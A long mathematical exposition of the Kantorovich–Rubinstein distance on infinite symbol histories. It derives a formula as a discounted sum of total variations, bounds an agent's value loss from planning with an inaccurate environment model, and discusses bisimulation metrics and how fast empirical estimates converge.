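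The space is compact because every sequence of histories has a convergent subsequence. Since there are finitely many symbols, infinitely many members of the sequence start with the same symbol x₀. Infinitely many of those continue with the same symbol x₁, and so on. We can then choose a member that starts with x₀, a later one that starts with x₀x₁, a still later one that starts with x₀x₁x₂, and so on. The n-th choice is within γⁿ of the history x₀x₁x₂…, so the subsequence converges to it. With infinitely many symbols, the space would not be compact, because we could choose an infinite sequence of histories that all start with different symbols and are therefore at distance 1 from one another.

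The earlier results for compact spaces therefore apply. Every sequence of beliefs about histories has a convergent subsequence, and W metrizes weak convergence. Since no two histories are more than 1 apart, W also equals FM, the version restricted to test functions with values between −1 and 1.

Convergence is easier to describe here than on the number line. If an event depends only on the first k symbols, any history where it occurs is at least γ^(k−1) away from any history where it doesn't, so the function that is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere is Lipschitz. When beliefs converge in W, the probability of every such event therefore converges to its probability under the limit. The same may not hold for events that depend on the whole history. Suppose μₙ assigns probability 1 to a gambler winning n times and then losing forever. Its distance from the belief that the gambler is certain to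 win every time is γⁿ, so μₙ converges to that belief as n grows, even though every μₙ assigns probability 0 to always winning.

### Deriving the formula

Histories that first differ at index t differ somewhere in their first k symbols exactly when k ≥ t + 1. The weights (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) from k = t + 1 onward add up to γ^t, so

d(h,h′) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(k−1) D_k(h,h′),

where D_k is 1 if the histories differ in their first k symbols and 0 otherwise. The proof for the number line split |x − y| in a similar way, according to the thresholds that separate x from y.

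For a lower bound on W, we need a 1-Lipschitz function. Let A_k be the set of words of length k that are more probable under μ than under ν, and let s_k(h) be 1 if the first k symbols of h form a word in A_k and 0 otherwise. The difference between the expectations of s_k under μ and ν is TV_k, since A_k is the event that best separates the two distributions. Define

f(h) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(k−1) s_k(h).

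The values s_k(h) and s_k(h′) differ by at most D_k(h,h′), so |f(h) − f(h′)| ≤ d(h,h′) and f is 1-Lipschitz. Its expected values under the two beliefs differ by (1 − γ) Σ γ^(k−1) TV_k, so W is at least this large.

For the upper bound, we need a coupling under which the two histories agree for as long as possible. The expected distance under any coupling is (1 − γ) Σ γ^(k−1) P(D_k = 1), and P(D_k = 1) is at least TV_k. We therefore want a single coupling for which P(D_k = 1) = TV_k for every k.

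For a fixed length n, we first match as much of μ's mass with ν's as possible at each word of length n. At each word of length n − 1, we then match as much as possible of the mass left over among its extensions, and we continue in this way towards the root. Once we have dealt with a word w, at most one of the two beliefs has unmatched mass there, so the mass matched within w is the smaller of μ(w) and ν(w). The sum of these matched masses over all words of length k is 1 − TV_k, and this is the probability that the two histories agree on their first k symbols.

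We then continue each history beyond its first n symbols according to its own belief. This gives a coupling of μ and ν with P(D_k = 1) = TV_k for every k ≤ n. The later terms add at most γⁿ to the expected distance, because their weights sum to γⁿ. Letting n go to infinity proves the formula. These couplings also have a weakly convergent subsequence, and its limit satisfies P(D_k = 1) = TV_k for every k because each D_k depends on only finitely many symbols.

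Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025), in *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains*, prove the formula for sequences of labels that a finite Markov chain generates. They set 1/γ equal to the number of labels and remark that this choice is arbitrary. Kloeckner (2013), in *A geometric study of Wasserstein spaces*, proves a version for every compact ultrametric space by giving lengths to the branches of the tree. In our case, the branch that leads into a word of length k has length (γ^(k−1) − γ^k)/2. To get from one history to another, we climb to the last word they share and descend again, and the total length of this route is γ^t. An optimal plan carries no more mass along a branch than it has to, which is |μ(w) − ν(w)| for the branch into w. Hence

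W(μ,ν) = Σ ½(γ^(k−1) − γ^k) |μ(w) − ν(w)|,

where the sum runs over all nonempty words w and k is the length of w. For each k, the absolute differences add up to 2 TV_k, so this is the same formula. It also shows that W is simply a weighted sum of differences between word probabilities.

### Two coins

Let μ describe endless tosses of a fair coin and ν endless tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. For one toss, the total variation is TV₁ = 0.1. For two tosses, only the word HH is more probable under ν (0.36 against 0.25), so TV₂ = 0.11. For three tosses, HHH contributes 0.216 − 0.125 = 0.091, and each of the three words with two heads contributes 0.144 − 0.125 = 0.019, so TV₃ = 0.148. For four tosses, the same calculation gives about 0.163.

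With γ = 1/2, the first four terms of the formula are

0.05 + 0.0275 + 0.0185 + 0.0102 ≈ 0.106.

The first ten terms add up to 0.1183, and the full sum is about 0.1185. The total variation over whole histories is 1, as it was for the coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501.

The coupling for two tosses illustrates the backward construction. The two beliefs share mass 0.25 at HH, 0.24 at HT, 0.24 at TH and 0.16 at TT, a total of 0.89. The fair coin has 0.01 left over at HT, 0.01 at TH and 0.09 at TT, and the biased coin has 0.11 left over at HH. We first match the 0.01 at HT with HH, because both begin with H. The remaining 0.10, at TH and TT, must also be matched with HH, which differs from them at the first toss. So the histories agree on the first toss with probability 0.9 and on both tosses with probability 0.89, as the total variations require.

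A simpler approach works forwards, making each toss agree with the highest possible probability given that all earlier tosses agreed. This keeps the histories together through two tosses with probability only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Völlering (2016), in *On maximal agreement couplings*, states that a coupling with P(D_k = 1) = TV_k for every k exists under much more general conditions, including infinitely many symbols. But his proof continues each belief with its own conditional probabilities at every step. For the two coins this is the forward coupling, which gives 0.81 instead of the 0.89 required by the theorem. The backward construction avoids this problem when there are finitely many symbols. *Consistent estimation in subcritical birth-and-death processes* (2025) uses couplings of this kind, under the name "maximal exit time couplings", to compare two models of a population.

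### W as a guessing game

Total variation measures how well we can tell two beliefs apart. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between μ and ν, draws a history from the chosen belief, and shows us its first k symbols. Our best guess about which belief it came from is right with probability (1 + TV_k)/2.

Now suppose we always see the first symbol, and after each symbol the display stops with probability 1 − γ. We then see exactly k symbols with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), so our best guess is right with probability (1 + W)/2. For the two coins with γ = 1/2, this is about 0.56, whereas we would always be right if we could see the whole history.

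Very different disagreements can produce the same W. In one alternative to the fair coin, the first toss lands heads with probability 0.625 and all later tosses are fair. Every TV_k is then 0.125, so W = 0.125 for any γ. In a second alternative, the first three tosses are fair and every later toss lands heads. TV₁, TV₂ and TV₃ are then 0, and TV₄, TV₅ and TV₆ are 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. With γ = 1/2, the second alternative's distance from the fair coin is 1/12, or about 0.083, so it is closer than the first. With γ = 0.9, its distance is about 0.66, so it is farther away than the first.

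### The discount factor sets the horizon

If two beliefs agree on the first T symbols, the first T terms of the formula are zero. The remaining weights add up to γ^T, so W ≤ γ^T. This bound is exact if the beliefs can be told apart with certainty from symbol T + 1. To guarantee W ≤ 0.01, the beliefs must agree on the first 7 symbols if γ = 1/2, the first 44 if γ = 0.9, and the first 459 if γ = 0.99.

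A small W also limits the disagreement about early symbols. TV_k never decreases as k grows, because seeing more symbols cannot make the beliefs harder to tell apart. All the terms from k onward therefore contain at least TV_k, and

TV_k ≤ W / γ^(k−1).

Banse and colleagues use this inequality to choose how far ahead to trust an approximate model. Suppose W = 0.001 and we can accept errors of up to 0.1 in the probability of any event. The bound guarantees this accuracy for events in the first 7 steps if γ = 1/2 and in the first 44 if γ = 0.9. For longer periods, the bound soon exceeds 1 and becomes uninformative.

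For the two coins, raising γ from 1/2 to 0.9 increases W from 0.1185 to about 0.228. The beliefs are the same, but the guessing game now averages 10 tosses instead of 2, and more tosses reveal more about the coin. As γ approaches 1, W approaches the total variation over whole histories, which is 1 here. As γ approaches 0, W approaches TV₁, which is 0.1.

The choice of γ does not affect which sequences of beliefs converge, but it affects how many steps a bound such as W ≤ 0.01 covers. In an example with γ = 1/2, Kosoy multiplies the distances by 2ⁿ after n observations, so that a given bound always covers the same number of steps beyond the latest observation.

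### Small errors at every step

Many models are slightly wrong at every step. Suppose that, after any past on which two histories agree, the beliefs' distributions for the next symbol are at total variation at most δ. The forward coupling then keeps the histories together through k steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^k, so TV_k ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^k. Putting this into the formula and summing the geometric series gives

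W ≤ δ / (1 − γ + γδ).

Banse and colleagues derive the same bound for Markov chains that match each other approximately, with δ as the allowed error in their transitions.

For the coins, δ = 0.1, and the bound is about 0.18 for γ = 1/2 and 0.53 for γ = 0.9. Both are well above the exact distances because the forward coupling separates the histories too early. The bound is more useful for showing that W tends to zero as δ does. For coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501, the bound is about 0.002 when γ = 1/2 and 0.01 when γ = 0.9, although the total variation over whole histories is still 1.

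The same bound applies to a gambler with two slot machines. Suppose two environments differ only in the left machine, which pays with probability 0.30 in one and 0.31 in the other. If the gambler follows the same policy in both, the two beliefs about the next symbol, given the same past, never differ by more than 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the KR distance is therefore at most about 0.092.

If the gambler always plays the right machine, the distance is zero, even if the left machine always pays in one environment and never pays in the other. This policy never produces evidence about the left machine. To compare the environments, we would have to consider more than one policy. If we instead hold the environment fixed and change the policy only from step T onward (counting from 0), the beliefs agree about the first T symbols and are at most γ^T apart.

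### Computing the distance

We can approximate W by adding up the first n terms of the formula. The remainder is between γⁿ TV_n and γⁿ, because TV_k is at least TV_n and at most 1 for all k ≥ n. With γ = 1/2, we can use ten terms to place W for the two coins between 0.1185 and 0.1193. With γ = 0.9, the first ten terms add up to 0.110, and we can conclude only that W is between 0.199 and 0.459.

TV_k is unusually easy to calculate for the coins because the probability of a word depends only on its number of heads, so there are only k + 1 cases to consider. In general, a direct calculation has to go through all 2^k words of length k. Banse and colleagues prove that computing W exactly for two Markov chains is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof uses chains that toss k coins with different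 biases, once each, and then output zeros forever. Computing the total variation between two such sequences is #P-hard, and an algorithm for W could be used to compute it. Computing the truncated sum is also #P-hard.

Approximate answers are much cheaper if random errors are acceptable. Draw a history from μ, stop it after a random number of steps as in the guessing game, and call the resulting word w. Then compute

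max(0, 1 − ν(w)/μ(w)).

For words of length k, the average of this quantity under μ is the sum of μ(w) − ν(w) over the words that are more probable under μ than under ν, which is TV_k. Averaging over the random length gives W. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so the mean of 10,000 independent draws has a standard error of at most 0.005. For a Markov chain with finitely many states, we can compute the probability of a given word step by step, without listing any other words.

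In *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric*, Banse, Romao and colleagues (2024) use W to decide where a simplified model needs more detail. Their algorithm starts with a coarse Markov model of a system's outputs. In each round, it tries splitting each state according to the output that comes next, computes the distance between the old model and each new one, and keeps the split that produces the largest distance. They use γ = 1/2, which favors splits that affect early outputs over those that affect later ones.

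## What does closeness guarantee about an agent's decisions?

If an agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards, the KR distance limits how much the agent can lose by planning with a wrong model. Let r_t be the reward at step t, a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the whole history up to and including the symbol h_t. The utility of the history is

U(h) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t r_t, summed over t ≥ 0.

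The factor 1 − γ normalises the sum, so that U also lies between 0 and 1. If two histories first differ at index t, they share the rewards r_0, …, r_(t−1), and each later pair of rewards differs by at most 1. Therefore

|U(h) − U(h′)| ≤ (1 − γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t = d(h,h′),

and U is 1-Lipschitz.

Write μ^π for the belief that a policy π and an environment μ determine, and call the expected utility under this belief the value V_μ(π). By the easy half of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem,

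|V_μ(π) − V_ν(π)| ≤ W(μ^π,ν^π).

For the two coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 of heads, a reward of 1 for each head gives values of 0.5 and 0.6, a gap of 0.1. For γ = 1/2, W is 0.1185. The gap rises to W if we instead give a reward of 1 at every step where the tosses so far are more probable under the biased coin, because the utility is then the test function we used to prove the lower bound in the formula for W on histories. That function is always a discounted sum of rewards, so W is the largest difference in value that any assignment of rewards between 0 and 1 can produce.

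### Acting on the wrong environment

A model can be perfectly accurate for one policy and still be unsafe to plan with. Suppose the left slot machine always pays 1 and the right one pays 1 with probability 0.5. The gambler's model is accurate for the right machine but predicts that the left one never pays. The best policy in the model is to play right forever, which never reveals the mistake and earns an average of 0.5 per play instead of 1.

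We therefore define the distance between two environments as the largest KR distance over all policies:

W_max(μ,ν) = max over π of W(μ^π,ν^π).

The maximum exists because the policies form a compact space and both beliefs depend continuously on the policy. W_max is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality because W does. In the example, W_max equals 1 because a gambler who always plays left wins every time in reality but never wins in the model.

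Now let π_μ be an optimal policy in μ and π_ν an optimal policy in ν. The loss from using π_μ in ν is

V_ν(π_ν) − V_ν(π_μ) = [V_ν(π_ν) − V_μ(π_ν)] + [V_μ(π_ν) − V_μ(π_μ)] + [V_μ(π_μ) − V_ν(π_μ)].

The first and third brackets compare the same policy in two environments, so each is at most W_max(μ,ν). The second is at most zero because π_μ is optimal in μ. The loss is therefore at most 2 W_max(μ,ν). If the agent only finds a policy within ε of the best in μ, the bound rises by ε.

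We cannot drop the factor of 2. Suppose the result of the gambler's first play repeats forever, whatever the gambler does later. In μ both machines win with probability 0.5, so choosing left is as good as choosing right. In ν the left machine wins with probability 0.4 and the right with 0.6. Whichever machine the gambler chooses, every TV_k is 0.1, so W_max is 0.1. But in ν, choosing left loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 compared with choosing right, which is twice W_max.

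### Errors that repeat at every step

We rarely know W_max directly, but we may know how accurate a model is from one step to the next. Suppose that after every history and action, the two environments' probabilities for the next observation differ by at most δ in total variation. The earlier bound on W for such errors holds for every policy, so

W_max(μ,ν) ≤ δ / (1 − γ + γδ).

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound was about 0.092, so a policy that is optimal in the model loses at most about 0.18 in reality.

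The bound on W_max is exact for a machine that may break. In both environments, a machine that has failed never pays again. The machine never fails in one environment and fails with probability δ at each step in the other. The beliefs about the first k results then differ by 1 − (1 − δ)^k in total variation, which makes the inequality an equality. A gambler who ignores the risk of failure overestimates the value of playing by exactly this amount.

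Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the corresponding result for Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the reward and next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the model has the right rewards, their bound on the normalised value gap is γδ/(1 − γ + γδ). It is smaller by a factor of γ because both processes start in the same state, so the first reward is always right. They also use the three-bracket argument to show that the model's optimal policy loses at most twice this amount.

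The older simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives a bound of γδ/(1 − γ) on the same scale. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02 this is 1.98, which is useless because values never differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr's bound is 0.66. The older proof counts a further δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all of the probability has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr track the probability on which the two processes still agree, much like the forward coupling. They point out that the error then acts like a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − δ) in place of γ.

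Even the exact bound is large unless δ is well below 1 − γ. When δ = 1 − γ, it equals 1/(1 + γ), which is more than half the range of utility. An agent that plans over about 100 steps therefore needs a model whose chance of error per step is much smaller than 1 in 100.

### Utilities with a longer horizon than the metric

The discount factor in the utility need not match the one in the metric. Let the utility use β and the metric γ. If β < γ, nothing goes wrong, because β^t ≤ γ^t and the utility is still 1-Lipschitz. If β > γ, two histories that first differ at index t can differ in utility by β^t, which is (β/γ)^t times their distance. This ratio has no upper bound, so the utility is not Lipschitz. We can write

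β^t = (γ^t)^α, where α = log β / log γ,

so the utility satisfies |U(h) − U(h′)| ≤ d(h,h′)^α with α between 0 and 1. A function of this kind is called Hölder continuous. Averaging over an optimal coupling and applying Jensen's inequality gives

|V_μ(π) − V_ν(π)| ≤ W(μ^π,ν^π)^α.

For γ = 0.5 and β = 0.9, α is about 0.152. A distance of 0.01 then guarantees only that the values differ by at most about 0.5.

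Some pairs of beliefs reach the bound. Suppose two environments behave identically and give no reward for 7 steps, after which one gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. Their KR distance is 0.5^7, or about 0.008, but their values differ by 0.9^7, or about 0.48. Often, however, the bound is far too loose. For the two coins it is 0.1185^0.152 ≈ 0.72, but the KR distance for γ = 0.9 limits the gap to 0.228 for any rewards discounted at that rate. If we still have the beliefs or the one-step error, it is better to recompute the distance with the utility's own discount factor.

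Some utilities have no such bound. Let the utility be 1 if a certain button is never pressed and 0 otherwise. A history where the first press comes at step n is within γ^n of a history with no press, but their utilities differ by 1. Two beliefs can therefore be as close as we like in W even though their expected utilities differ by 1.

This can ruin a decision. Suppose that in μ the left action never presses the button and the right action presses it by accident with probability p each time, while in ν the two actions are swapped. The one-step error is p, so W_max is at most p/(1 − γ + γp), which tends to zero as p does. Always choosing left is optimal in μ, but in ν it eventually presses the button with probability 1 and so loses the entire utility, however small p is.

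The same example makes learning hard, because the agent needs on the order of 1/p trials to find out which action is dangerous, and it doesn't know p. An objective is PAC-learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples that we can fix without knowing the transition probabilities. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements such as "the button is never pressed". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that an objective written in this language is PAC-learnable if and only if its truth depends only on a bounded number of steps.

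Continuity is enough to avoid the problem. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, use the metric on histories with γ = 1/2 and prove that every continuous objective is PAC-learnable if we ignore limits on computation. Since the space of histories is compact, a continuous objective is uniformly continuous, so for any given accuracy some finite horizon is enough, and the agent can use a known finite-horizon algorithm. Their applications include reward machines, which let a reward depend on the past through a finite automaton.

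Yang and colleagues also show that continuity is not necessary. For example, if only a deliberate choice can press the button, the agent gets utility 1 without learning anything, by never making that choice.

We can make the button's utility continuous by giving a reward of 1 at every step before the first press and 0 afterwards. If the first press comes at step n, the utility is 1 − γ^n, which is 1-Lipschitz. But with γ = 0.9, a first press at step 44 lowers the utility by less than 0.01, so this is a reasonable substitute only if late presses matter less.

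### Models of continuous states

The metric γ^t treats any two different observations as completely different. Suppose an object moves 1 centimetre per step and a model predicts 1.01. Every predicted position is wrong, so the KR distance between the two beliefs about histories is 1, its maximum. But the model may still be quite good for an agent whose rewards vary gradually with position.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure errors with the KR distance on the states themselves. Let Δ be the largest KR distance between the model's distribution for the next state and the true one. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can increase the KR distance between two distributions of the current state. If e_n is the error of the model's prediction n steps ahead, for a fixed sequence of actions, then

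e_n ≤ K e_(n−1) + Δ.

The first term is the earlier error, which one more step can stretch by at most K, and the second is the new error. It follows that e_n ≤ Δ(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)). For a process with a single action and rewards that are L-Lipschitz in the state, summing over time bounds the normalised value gap by

γLΔ / (1 − γK),

provided that γK < 1.

With γ = 0.9, L = 1 and Δ = 0.01, this is about 0.016 for K = 0.5, 0.09 for K = 1 and 0.9 for K = 1.1. For K above 1.11 there is no bound. The argument works with the K of either the model or the environment, so we can use the smaller one. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the Lipschitz constant of a neural network used as a model.

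K can exceed 1 even in ordinary environments. In one example, a grid with obstacles, K is 2 because an agent in one of two neighbouring cells may be blocked while an agent in the other moves away. The bound on value then requires γ < 1/2.

Several recent papers deal with the same condition. If V is the optimal value as a function of the starting state, *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) shows that, when rewards are not normalised, one step of planning turns a Lipschitz constant L_V into at most L + γK L_V. If γK < 1, repeated planning therefore keeps the constant below L/(1 − γK). *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) assumes that the constant for transitions is below 1.

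Without such a condition, the value may not be Lipschitz even if rewards and transitions are. In an example from *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026), the state is a number s between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step until it reaches 1, and the reward is s. For γ = 1/2 and s = 2^(−k), the discounted sum of rewards is (k + 2)s, while from s = 0 it is zero. The slope between these two points is k + 2, which grows without limit as s approaches 0. A tiny error, measured in KR distance, can then cause a much larger error in value. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) finds that, under its assumptions, planning for the worst case within any positive Wasserstein distance of the model makes the value locally Lipschitz again.

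Other work replaces the largest one-step error with an average. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) bounds a policy's value gap by the sum of its expected one-step errors in the states it visits, with each KR error weighted by the Lipschitz constant of the model's value for the remaining steps. This is useful when the model is poor only in states the agent never visits. But the gambler who never tries the left machine also has an average error of zero, however wrong the model is about that machine. Comparing policies requires a bound that covers all of them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives one for a whole class of policies, assuming their values share a Lipschitz constant.

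### Building the metric from the rewards

Instead of assuming that values are Lipschitz in a given metric, we can construct a metric in which they must be. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, did this to decide which states of a large MDP can be merged. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to each class of bisimilar states with the same probability. Exact bisimilarity is fragile, because a tiny change in one probability can destroy it. They replaced it with a distance d, the bisimulation metric, that satisfies

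d(s,s′) = max over a of [(1 − γ)|R(s,a) − R(s′,a)| + γ W_d(P(s,a),P(s′,a))].

Here R(s,a) is the reward, P(s,a) is the distribution of the next state, and W_d is the KR distance computed with d as the distance between states. So two states are close if every action gives them similar rewards and takes them to states that are close in the same sense.

The definition is circular, but exactly one bounded d satisfies it. If we change d by at most ε everywhere, the expected distance under any coupling changes by at most ε, so W_d does too. The right-hand side then changes by at most γε. If we start with d = 0 and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, the error is therefore multiplied by at most γ each time, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) uses this argument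 for infinite state spaces.

For example, suppose state v gives a reward of 1 forever and state u gives a reward of 0 forever. States s and t give no reward, then move to v with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51 respectively, and otherwise to u. With only one action, d(u,v) = (1 − γ) + γd(u,v), so d(u,v) = 1. The distance between s and t is γ × 0.01, or 0.009 for γ = 0.9. Their values are 0.450 and 0.459, which also differ by 0.009.

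In general, the optimal values V*(s) and V*(s′), normalised as before, never differ by more than d(s,s′). To prove this, we compute the optimal value by working backwards from V_0 = 0:

V_(n+1)(s) = max over a of [(1 − γ)R(s,a) + γ E V_n(next state)].

Suppose V_n is 1-Lipschitz for d. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, its expectations under P(s,a) and P(s′,a) differ by at most W_d(P(s,a), P(s′,a)). The two bracketed terms for the same action then differ by at most d(s,s′), and so do their maxima over actions. So V_(n+1) is also 1-Lipschitz, and the limit V* inherits the property.

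To merge states, Ferns and colleagues choose a few of them as seeds, group the states within ε of each seed, and average the rewards and transition probabilities in each group. The optimal value of a group then differs from that of any of its members by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for γ = 0.9. (*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a different way to coarsen an MDP, which keeps a credal set of transition probabilities instead of an average.)

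They tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid and compared it with a version based on total variation, which puts any two states that are not exactly bisimilar at distance 1 when it compares distributions. For γ = 0.9, the total variation version went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything as ε increased, while the KR version merged states more gradually. But the total variation version was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute.

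Computing d is still difficult because each round requires a KR distance for every action and every pair of states. Reaching an error of at most 0.01 takes 44 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) turns the equation into a game whose position is a pair of states. One player chooses an action and collects the difference in rewards. An opponent then chooses a coupling of the two next-state distributions, from which chance draws the next pair. The first player maximises the discounted total, the opponent minimises it, and the value of the game is d(s,s′). The game can be solved by policy iteration, which improves a complete strategy in each round. In Pérez's experiments, this was more efficient than repeatedly applying the equation.

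The metric can also compare two MDPs with the same actions if we combine their states into one MDP and measure the distance between the two starting states. Unlike W_max, the metric depends on a particular reward function. Two environments that look completely different can be at distance zero if they offer the same rewards for the same actions. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develop the theory for states that belong to different MDPs.

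The maximum over actions makes the metric pessimistic, because it counts differences between states even under actions that no sensible agent would take. Castro's 2020 version follows a fixed policy instead and bounds the difference between two states' values under that policy. Researchers use it to train neural networks that compress images into short lists of numbers, aiming to make the distance between two lists match the bisimulation distance between the states. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) applies this idea to exploration. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the weight between rewards and transitions change during training and proves a value bound for its revised metric. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) adapts the recursive definition to measure how consistently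 language-model agents behave.

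## How much data does it take to estimate a belief in this distance?

The bounds on an agent's losses assume that we know how far its model is from the truth. If the model comes from data, this distance depends on how much data there is. Suppose we draw n independent outcomes from a belief μ. The empirical measure μ̂ₙ puts mass 1/n on each outcome.

If μ has no point masses, the total variation between μ̂ₙ and μ is 1 for every n, as it was for the evenly spaced points in our comparison with the uniform belief. On a compact space, however, W(μ̂ₙ,μ) tends to zero with probability 1. By the law of large numbers, the sample average of each continuous function converges with probability 1 to its expectation under μ. With probability 1, this happens simultaneously for every function in the sequence g₁, g₂, … that we used to prove that the space of beliefs is compact. So μ̂ₙ converges to μ weakly,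 and therefore in W.

### Rates on the line and in higher dimensions

On the interval from 0 to 1, W is the area between the distribution functions. The empirical distribution function at t is the fraction of the sample at or below t, which has mean F(t) and standard deviation √(F(t)(1 − F(t))/n). This is at most 1/(2√n), so

E W(μ̂ₙ,μ) ≤ 1/(2√n).

With 10,000 observed outcomes, the expected distance is at most 0.005. No general bound can shrink faster than n^(−1/2), because if μ is a fair coin with outcomes 0 and 1, W is the gap between the observed frequency of heads and 1/2, which averages about 0.4/√n.

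In d dimensions, Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that the expected distance is at most a constant times

- n^(−1/2) if d = 1,
- n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) if d = 2,
- n^(−1/d) if d ≥ 3.

These rates require distant outcomes to be rare enough. It is enough for the expected value of |x|^q to be finite for some q > 2 if d is 1 or 2, or for some q > d/(d − 1) if d ≥ 3. Every belief on a bounded set satisfies this. With heavier tails, the sample tends to miss distant outcomes that contribute a lot to W. For example, if the density on the line falls off like |x|^(−2.5), the error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3).

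We can see why high dimensions are hard by taking μ uniform on the unit cube and measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. The points within r of a given sample point fill a volume of at most (2r)^d. If r = ½(2n)^(−1/d), the n sample points together reach at most half the cube. The other half of the mass must travel at least r, so

W ≥ ¼(2n)^(−1/d).

For d = 10 and a million samples, this is about 0.059, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many samples. The argument applies to any belief on n points, so a different choice of points and weights would not lower the bound.

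The rate of convergence depends on the dimension of the belief, which may be lower than that of the surrounding space. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) extends earlier results of Dudley on compact metric spaces. Suppose that about ε^(−s) balls of diameter ε cover the belief μ for all small ε, apart from a mass that shrinks fast enough with ε. If s > 2, the expected distance is at most of order n^(−1/s). A belief spread over a three-dimensional surface in a 1,000-dimensional space therefore has the rate n^(−1/3).

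Convergence can also be fast at first and slow later. If μ lies within m balls of radius Δ in a space of diameter at most 1, Weed and Bach bound the expected distance by 12√(m/n) as long as n ≤ m/(2Δ)². With 10 clusters of radius 0.001, this holds up to 2.5 million samples, where the bound is 0.024. Beyond that, more samples help only by showing how μ is distributed inside each cluster, and the dimension starts to affect the rate.

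With many samples, the distance W is unlikely to exceed its mean by much, so a bound on the mean is nearly a bound on W itself. Changing one of the n samples moves mass 1/n a distance of at most D, the diameter of the space, so W changes by at most D/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that W exceeds its mean by t or more is then at most exp(−2nt²/D²). For D = 1, n = 10,000 and t = 0.02, this bound is about 0.0003.

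### The rate for histories

Suppose there are b possible symbols at each step, and we observe n independent histories. The fraction of them that begin with a given word w has mean μ(w) and standard deviation at most √(μ(w)/n). Summing over the b^k words of length k and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E TV_k ≤ ½ Σ √(μ(w)/n) ≤ ½√(b^k/n).

Weed and Bach prove an estimate of this kind for partitions of general spaces. Here we can substitute it into the formula for W as a discounted sum of total variations. The k-th term is then at most a constant times (γ√b)^k/√n, so the result depends on whether γ√b is below or above 1.

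If γ√b < 1, the series converges and

E W(μ̂ₙ,μ) ≤ (1 − γ)√b / (2(1 − γ√b)√n).

For b = 2 and γ = 0.5, this is about 1.21/√n. Halving the error takes 4 times the data.

If γ√b > 1, the terms grow with k, and for long words the bound on TV_k exceeds 1 and is useless. We therefore use it only up to the length K at which b^K is about n, and replace later total variations by 1. The terms after K add up to at most γ^K, and the terms before it to at most a constant times γ^K. Since K is about log n / log b, the error is of order

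γ^K ≈ n^(−log(1/γ)/log b).

In the borderline case γ√b = 1, the terms up to K are all about the same size, and the bound is of order n^(−1/2) log n.

For b = 2 and γ = 0.9, the exponent is about 0.152. Doubling the data lets us estimate the probabilities of words one symbol longer, which multiplies the error by only 0.9. Halving the error takes about 6.6 more symbols, which requires about 96 times the data. For γ = 0.99, halving the error requires about 6 × 10²⁰ times the data.

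Fair coin tosses attain this rate. A sample of n histories contains at most n different words of length k, and all 2^k words are equally probable, so TV_k ≥ 1 − n/2^k. With γ = 0.9 and n = 2²⁰ (about a million), W is at least 0.11 for every sample, and its expected value is at most 0.153.

The exponent agrees with Weed and Bach's rate. Covering the space of histories at scale γ^k takes b^k cylinders, so the space has dimension s = log b / log(1/γ), which exceeds 2 exactly when γ√b > 1. For b = 2 and γ = 0.9, the dimension is about 6.6. *On the mean speed of convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (Boissard and Le Gouic, 2011) gives a general bound based on covering numbers, which has the same exponent. The constant in that bound is about 34 in this example, compared with about 1.4 from the direct calculation.

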